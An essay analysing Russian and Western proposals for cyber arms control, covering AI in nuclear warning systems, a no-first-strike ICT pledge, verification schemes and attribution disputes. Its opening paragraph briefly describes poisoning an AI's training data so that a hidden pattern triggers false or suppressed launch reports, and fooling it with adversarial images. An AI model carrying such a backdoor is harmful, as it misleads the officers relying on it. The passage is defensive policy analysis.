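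AI adds another danger, because an attacker can mislead it without breaking it. For example, if a program learns to recognise missile launches from satellite images, someone who slips doctored examples into its training data could train it to report a launch, or ignore one, whenever a particular pattern appears. Karasev calls this a "cognitive bomb". Even if the training data is clean, an attacker who understands the program can prepare an image that fools it later. Experiments have shown that very small changes to a picture can completely change how a recognition system classifies it.

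Karasev also describes a "hybrid" attack, in which an intruder breaks into the network and then alters the data that reach the operator. The operator may follow every procedure and still make a terrible decision. He therefore thinks conventional cyber defences, which mainly keep intruders out, are not enough for AI systems.

Warning systems can fail without any attacker. In September 1983 Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Karasev does not mention the episode, but he quotes Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer's view that when strategic stability is under threat, "some remainder of human slowness is a good thing". AI that sorts the data faster may give an officer like Petrov more time to doubt a warning, but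 he may also have less reason to doubt it if the system has usually been right.

Karasev does not say what the recommendations would contain. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto proposes that states build on an OSCE agreement under which they already exchange military information and notify each other of exercises. Nuclear powers could, for instance, tell each other whether AI helps to interpret their warning data and who has to confirm an alarm. They could hardly share technical details, because these would show an attacker where to begin.

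### The pledge not to strike first

Putin made his proposal on 25 September 2020, together with four offers to the United States: regular high-level talks, working hotlines, guarantees of non-interference in elections, and an agreement on preventing cyber incidents. He modelled the last on a 1972 agreement that helped American and Soviet warships avoid dangerous encounters. He then invited all countries to promise not to be the first to strike with ICTs. According to PIR Center, Moscow and Washington never discussed the pledge in detail.

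A pledge like this needs a definition of a strike. Karasev notes that states have not agreed on what counts as an armed attack in cyberspace, and he thinks cyber operations would count as a use of armed force only in very limited circumstances. He uses an Obama-era presidential directive as an indication of what Washington regards as a significant attack. The directive refers to deaths, serious material losses and serious economic damage. With that threshold, the pledge would cover an attack that blacked out a city but not ordinary espionage. It would also allow a state to plant destructive code in a power grid and leave it there.

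"First" is no easier to define. Governments already attack each other's networks, and almost any of them could present its next operation as a response to an earlier one. The parties could agree to ignore everything before a certain date, but they would still have to decide whether a country under bombardment could reply with a cyberattack. If the pledge ruled that out, the country might bomb a radar station that it could otherwise have switched off with software.

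Karasev's preferred pledge would need a way to establish that a breach had occurred. About an hour before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems belonging to customers of the American company Viasat, in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia in May, nearly eleven weeks later. Russia routinely denies carrying out such operations. Had the pledge been in force, the accusation would have come too late to affect the opening of the war, and no agreed body could have ruled on it. Karasev himself complains that no international mechanism exists for investigating such incidents. Without one, every alleged breach of the pledge would end in the kind of public accusation he objects to.

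A false-flag attack could also make it look as though a state had broken its pledge. In a crisis, the pledge might then do harm, because the victim would feel betrayed as well as attacked.

Pledges not to use nuclear weapons first have a mixed record too. The Soviet Union made one in 1982, and Russia dropped it in 1993. China's pledge has been more credible, partly because China kept most of its warheads separate from its missiles for decades. It's hard to think of anything comparable that a cyber command could show to outsiders.

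The pledge could still be useful. Slow attribution is much less of a problem for imposing political consequences than for deciding whether to launch, and a government that expected to be exposed within a few months might hesitate to attack. A public promise would also give other states a standard to cite and put pressure on governments to bring their doctrine into line. The United States would find it awkward to reconcile the promise with "defend forward", while Russia would have little to rewrite, because its published doctrine assigns its forces no offensive operations. The proposal is therefore probably more attractive to Russia than to the United States.

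A narrower pledge, never to interfere with another state's nuclear command and warning systems, would suit Karasev's priorities better. The ban would apply even in response to an attack, so states wouldn't have to establish who struck first. Attribution would be as difficult as ever, but each nuclear power would have a strong reason of its own to comply, since an adversary that can't trust its warning systems may launch by mistake.

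## Where others disagree about treaties, verification and blame

Karasev's institute has published a more ambitious plan than his. In *Information Technologies and International Security*, Romashkina, Markov and Stefanovich (2023) propose that the UN develop a regime to control ICT weapons. The regime could include confidence-building measures, norms for preventing and ending cyber conflicts, and controls on proliferation. States might also limit or renounce offensive capabilities, ban attacks on specific targets, and adopt a convention against the malicious use of ICTs in the nuclear field.

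They argue mainly that the countries best equipped to attack also depend most on digital systems, so these countries have a great deal to lose if nobody accepts limits. The three admit that agreeing on limits and verifying them may seem impossible now, but point out that crises have often pushed states into agreements.

The plan is most concrete about nuclear forces. Governments would agree on lists of the infrastructure these forces depend on, and would treat any attempt to affect a listed system as an attempted disarming strike. Dmitry Stefanovich, who wrote the book's section on nuclear deterrence, thinks the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty could discuss such risks together. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine and the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review already treat attacks on nuclear command as possible grounds for using nuclear weapons.

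The lists could also make a crisis worse. Stefanovich notes that spying and sabotage use nearly identical tools, so a government that found an intruder in a listed system might not know which it was facing. If it had already declared every attempted intrusion to be the start of a disarming strike, it would find it harder to wait and investigate.

Arbatov is much less hopeful. In the book's foreword, he writes that he sees no present way to extend arms control to cyberweapons, and that abandoning traditional controls on nuclear and other weapons would rule out any constructive work on information warfare. New START has since expired, so by his reasoning the prospects have worsened.

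Papp (2019), an American, argues for a binding treaty with Moscow in *A Cyber Treaty with Russia*. He writes that a treaty can be useful even if it doesn't last, and gives the example of Bismarck's Reinsurance Treaty with Russia, which lasted three years. He wants negotiators to define their terms, list the prohibited targets and give experts a regular place to discuss suspected violations. The wording would have to be exact. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe even specified that an explosive charge had to split a gun barrel within 1.5 metres of the breech.

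Papp and Karasev would protect different things, however. Papp expects the treaty not to cover attacks on military command systems, but thinks it might protect air traffic control or a hospital's electricity supply. Karasev's first priority is nuclear command systems, which Papp would probably leave out.

### Existing law or a new treaty

Western governments have mostly preferred to apply existing international law and the voluntary UN norms, and to publicly blame states that break them. There is a good case for this. The UN Charter's ban on the use of force applies whatever the weapon, and demanding a new treaty may seem to imply that cyberattacks are legal until the treaty enters into force. Negotiations could take years while the technology changes. If nobody can verify compliance, a treaty may mainly restrain states that would have behaved well anyway. According to Romashkina and colleagues,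 the United States also thinks that states should first gain practical experience in managing incidents.

France used the norms in this way in April 2025. Its foreign ministry accused Russian military intelligence, the GRU, of using a hacking group called APT28 against about a dozen French organisations since 2021, and said this violated UN norms Russia had accepted. So a norm doesn't have to be binding to support an accusation. But Papp thought in 2019 that indictments and public shaming had done little to change Russian policy.

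Sergey Shitkov, Tatiana Polyakova and Aleksandr Smirnov argue for binding rules in a 2025 article in *MGIMO Review of International Relations*. They accept that voluntary norms help stability by giving states a clearer idea of what to expect from each other, but think the norms have less legitimacy without a treaty. They also argue that mistakes in military affairs have such serious consequences that the rules need precise, formal wording.

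Earlier agreements suggest that legal force alone doesn't make much difference. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 is binding, but Reinhold and Reuter point out that it lacks specific provisions for verification. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while it was a party to the convention. The United States and China reached only an informal understanding on commercial espionage in 2015, yet Papp thinks it probably reduced Chinese spying somewhat, though he considers its vagueness and lack of enforcement its fatal flaw.

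Russia can win support for a UN process more easily than for a treaty. In 2018, 119 states voted for its resolution on information security and 45 against, but only four states co-sponsored its treaty concept in 2023.

Asking governments how they interpret existing law is one way to find out whether it is enough. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, notes that only 37 states have published positions, fewer than a fifth of the UN's members. One of Karasev's main questions is when a cyberattack amounts to an armed attack. Existing law would leave that question open if the other states disagreed about the answer, but a treaty would add little on that point if they agreed.

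### What states could verify

Papp doubts that inspectors will ever visit cyber or signals intelligence facilities. Instead, technicians could investigate after an incident. They would study the code, trace its source, obtain records from internet providers and identify botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Such investigations could help verify a ban on attacking certain targets, but they require cooperation from the country where the traffic seems to originate. Alexey Markov, the second author of the IMEMO book, cites Vladimir Putin's complaint that American authorities had left 80 Russian inquiries about computer attacks unanswered.

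Thomas Reinhold and Christian Reuter, computer scientists at the Technical University of Darmstadt, want methods that can identify a cyberweapon before an attack. They criticise definitions that depend on a weapon's target, purpose and damage, because these can be applied only after the program has been used. They would instead assess a program's measurable technical features. That might help to settle what counts as a weapon, but inspectors would still need to see the program.

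Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023), in *ExTRUST*, try to get around this problem. They assume that a government that keeps a software flaw secret knows its own country's computers may have the same flaw. They also assume that the secret loses much of its value once another government has found the flaw, since that government may already have protected itself. Both governments would then have a reason to disclose the flaws they have in common, but neither wants to show the other its list.

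Under their proposal, each government first describes every flaw in a standard form, giving the affected product, the class of weakness and the faulty function in the code. Two teams that find the same flaw should therefore produce the same description. The governments could not safely compare scrambled descriptions, because a rival could scramble every plausible description and look for matches.

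The researchers use multi-party computation instead. Each government's computers turn its descriptions into pieces of data that reveal nothing by themselves. The participants' computers then compare the lists jointly, without reconstructing any of them, and report only the matches. The governments can then consider telling the software company, which can fix the flaw for everyone.

Suppose one state has ten flaws and another has twelve, with three in common. If they disclose those three, their stocks fall to seven and nine, and neither learns of a flaw it did not already know about. The system doesn't need a neutral authority to run it, and is designed for the case where all but one of the participants might cheat.

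The descriptions are still imperfect, because two different flaws can end up with the same description and two teams can describe the same flaw differently. More basically, the system finds only exploits that more than one state has, while the most valuable are likely to be those that only one state has. Governments don't have to enter these, so the system could shrink stockpiles but couldn't verify that they stay under a limit.

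How much it would shrink them depends on how often governments find the same flaws. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of a secret stockpile each year. If the same rate holds for government stockpiles, the early reductions would be small. But the overlap may be growing. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that states at the July 2026 meeting said AI was automating the discovery of vulnerabilities. Governments that run similar tools on the same software will probably find more of the same flaws.

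Two friendly governments could test the system with flaws that companies have already fixed. This would show, at little risk, how often separate teams write matching descriptions, but not whether Washington and Moscow would enter any flaws they cared about.

### Who may assign blame

Karasev objects that public attribution names culprits without due process, often for political reasons. In support, Romashkina and colleagues report that about 30 private security companies, most of them American, publish attribution reports, and that American organisations produce 90 percent of the reports. Markov, who wrote this part of the book, adds that a widely used catalogue of 130 hacking groups lists none funded by the United States or its allies. These figures are good evidence of selective attention, but they don't show that any particular accusation is false.

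Markov considers technical attribution fairly reliable but legal attribution, which assigns responsibility, much less so. Investigators may agree that the same people carried out two attacks and still disagree about who employs them.

Sometimes a government can show this link too. In April 2018 Dutch officers caught four Russians outside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The boot of their hired car contained equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks. The Dutch expelled the men and, in October, published photographs of the equipment, their diplomatic passports and a taxi receipt for a journey from a street beside a GRU building to a Moscow airport. Outsiders could check some of these details. Russia said the men had been on a routine trip.

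Most hackers never go near their targets, so the American indictment over the 2016 hacking of the Democratic National Committee is a more typical case. It names twelve GRU officers and describes how they searched for particular English phrases hours before the same phrases appeared in a blog post by "Guccifer 2.0", the persona that claimed responsibility. The indictment is detailed, but prosecutors did not publish the underlying records, and no court has tested the charges because the accused are in Russia. Papp explains that governments withhold evidence because revealing sources and methods can do more damage than the attack did.

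Joint attribution partly answers the charge that an accusation is one government's grudge. In May 2025 agencies from eleven countries accused a GRU unit of spying on companies delivering aid to Ukraine. They listed technical traces that companies could look for in their own networks, but readers still had to trust the agencies about the link to the GRU. All eleven countries supported Ukraine, and some share intelligence closely, so they may not have reached their conclusions independently.

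Experts can also agree on which country was behind an attack but not on which organisation. After an attack on Polish energy facilities in December 2025, the security company ESET pointed to Sandworm, a group that Western governments say is part of the GRU. Poland's national response team found links to a different group, one usually associated with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

Karasev is right that no impartial body exists to examine such evidence. Putin offered in 2018 to investigate the indicted GRU officers jointly with the Americans, but Papp thinks accepting such an offer from the accused party would have been unwise. Stefanovich's suggestion that the five nuclear powers discuss attribution procedures has a similar weakness, since any of them might be the suspect.

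A standing group of specialists, including some from countries outside both camps, would be more convincing. It could examine confidential evidence and publish its conclusions without revealing the sources. But Russia might not accept such a group. In June 2018, it voted against the decision that let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks.

Reinhold and Reuter have also proposed a way for an accused state to defend itself. The state would keep tamper-resistant records of the connections its networks make and let others check the relevant part after an incident. This might expose a false flag quickly enough to calm a crisis. But the records could only help rule out attacks from the networks they covered, and a state could attack from other networks.

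### The operations Karasev leaves out

In his 2022 survey, Karasev describes American operations at length, but not those that other governments attribute to Russia. American prosecutors have charged GRU officers over two attacks on Ukraine's power grid, the first of which left more than 200,000 customers without electricity in December 2015. The same indictment covers NotPetya and the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics. In 2021 Washington blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for a large espionage campaign that exploited software from SolarWinds.

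The omission affects his argument about escalation, because a reader who sees only the American examples can't judge which practices are most likely to cause a crisis. The Carnegie Endowment's *Integrating Cyber Into Warfighting* (2023) finds profound differences between the Russian and American approaches to offensive operations, including their treatment of collateral damage.

Karasev's statement that Russian doctrine assigns the armed forces no offensive operations also settles little. Saalman, Su and Saveleva Dovgal (2022) describe Russia's posture as moving from deterrence by denial (making attacks fail) towards deterrence by punishment (threatening to hurt the attacker). Punishment requires some means of inflicting harm. Comparing public doctrines is also a problem, because a government that publishes its offensive plans will look more aggressive than one that keeps them secret.

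Karasev does not answer this objection, but one can infer a reply from his view of public attribution. If an accusation made without an agreed procedure proves nothing, he should not present the alleged Russian operations as facts. He can treat American operations differently when American officials acknowledge them. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in June 2022 that his forces had carried out offensive operations in support of Ukraine.

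This is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't justify leaving the accusations out. Karasev could have marked them as unconfirmed, as he did with the press reports about Russia's power grid, and readers would then have seen what each side fears.

### Whether rules should cover content

The first UN expert group ended in 2005 without a substantive report, partly because of the dispute over content. According to Romashkina and colleagues, Russia and its supporters wanted the group to study threats from the content of information, while the United States thought it was enough to study the security of infrastructure.

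Shitkov, Polyakova and Smirnov defend the broad approach, arguing that attacks on systems and attempts to influence people belong together in practice. They say Washington avoids binding rules because it has the world's most powerful propaganda system and wants no limits on its use. Western governments also worry about content. Papp includes elections and social media among the areas exposed to attack, and UNIDIR lists disinformation among states' main concerns at the July 2026 meeting.

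It is hard to write a rule that stops covert manipulation without also restricting criticism. In 2015 Russia, China and four Central Asian states proposed that countries should not use ICTs to undermine one another's political, economic or social stability. A foreign newspaper's report on corruption could also undermine political stability. A narrower rule could forbid governments from forging documents or running fake accounts that pose as locals in other countries, whatever the message, though investigators would still have to prove who was responsible.

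Russia has already tested support for the broad approach, when it negotiated a UN convention against cybercrime. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’* explains that Moscow started the process but got a text about crimes such as hacking and fraud. Russia plans to ratify the convention with reservations.

Russia still wants to add to the UN Cybercrime Convention. In August 2026 its UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, called for a protocol against the use of new technologies for terrorism, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a protocol. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, sees the meeting as another opening for Russia's efforts to control information. A protocol confined to terrorist crimes could attract wide support, but Russia would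 need a much broader text to get the rules on content it originally wanted.
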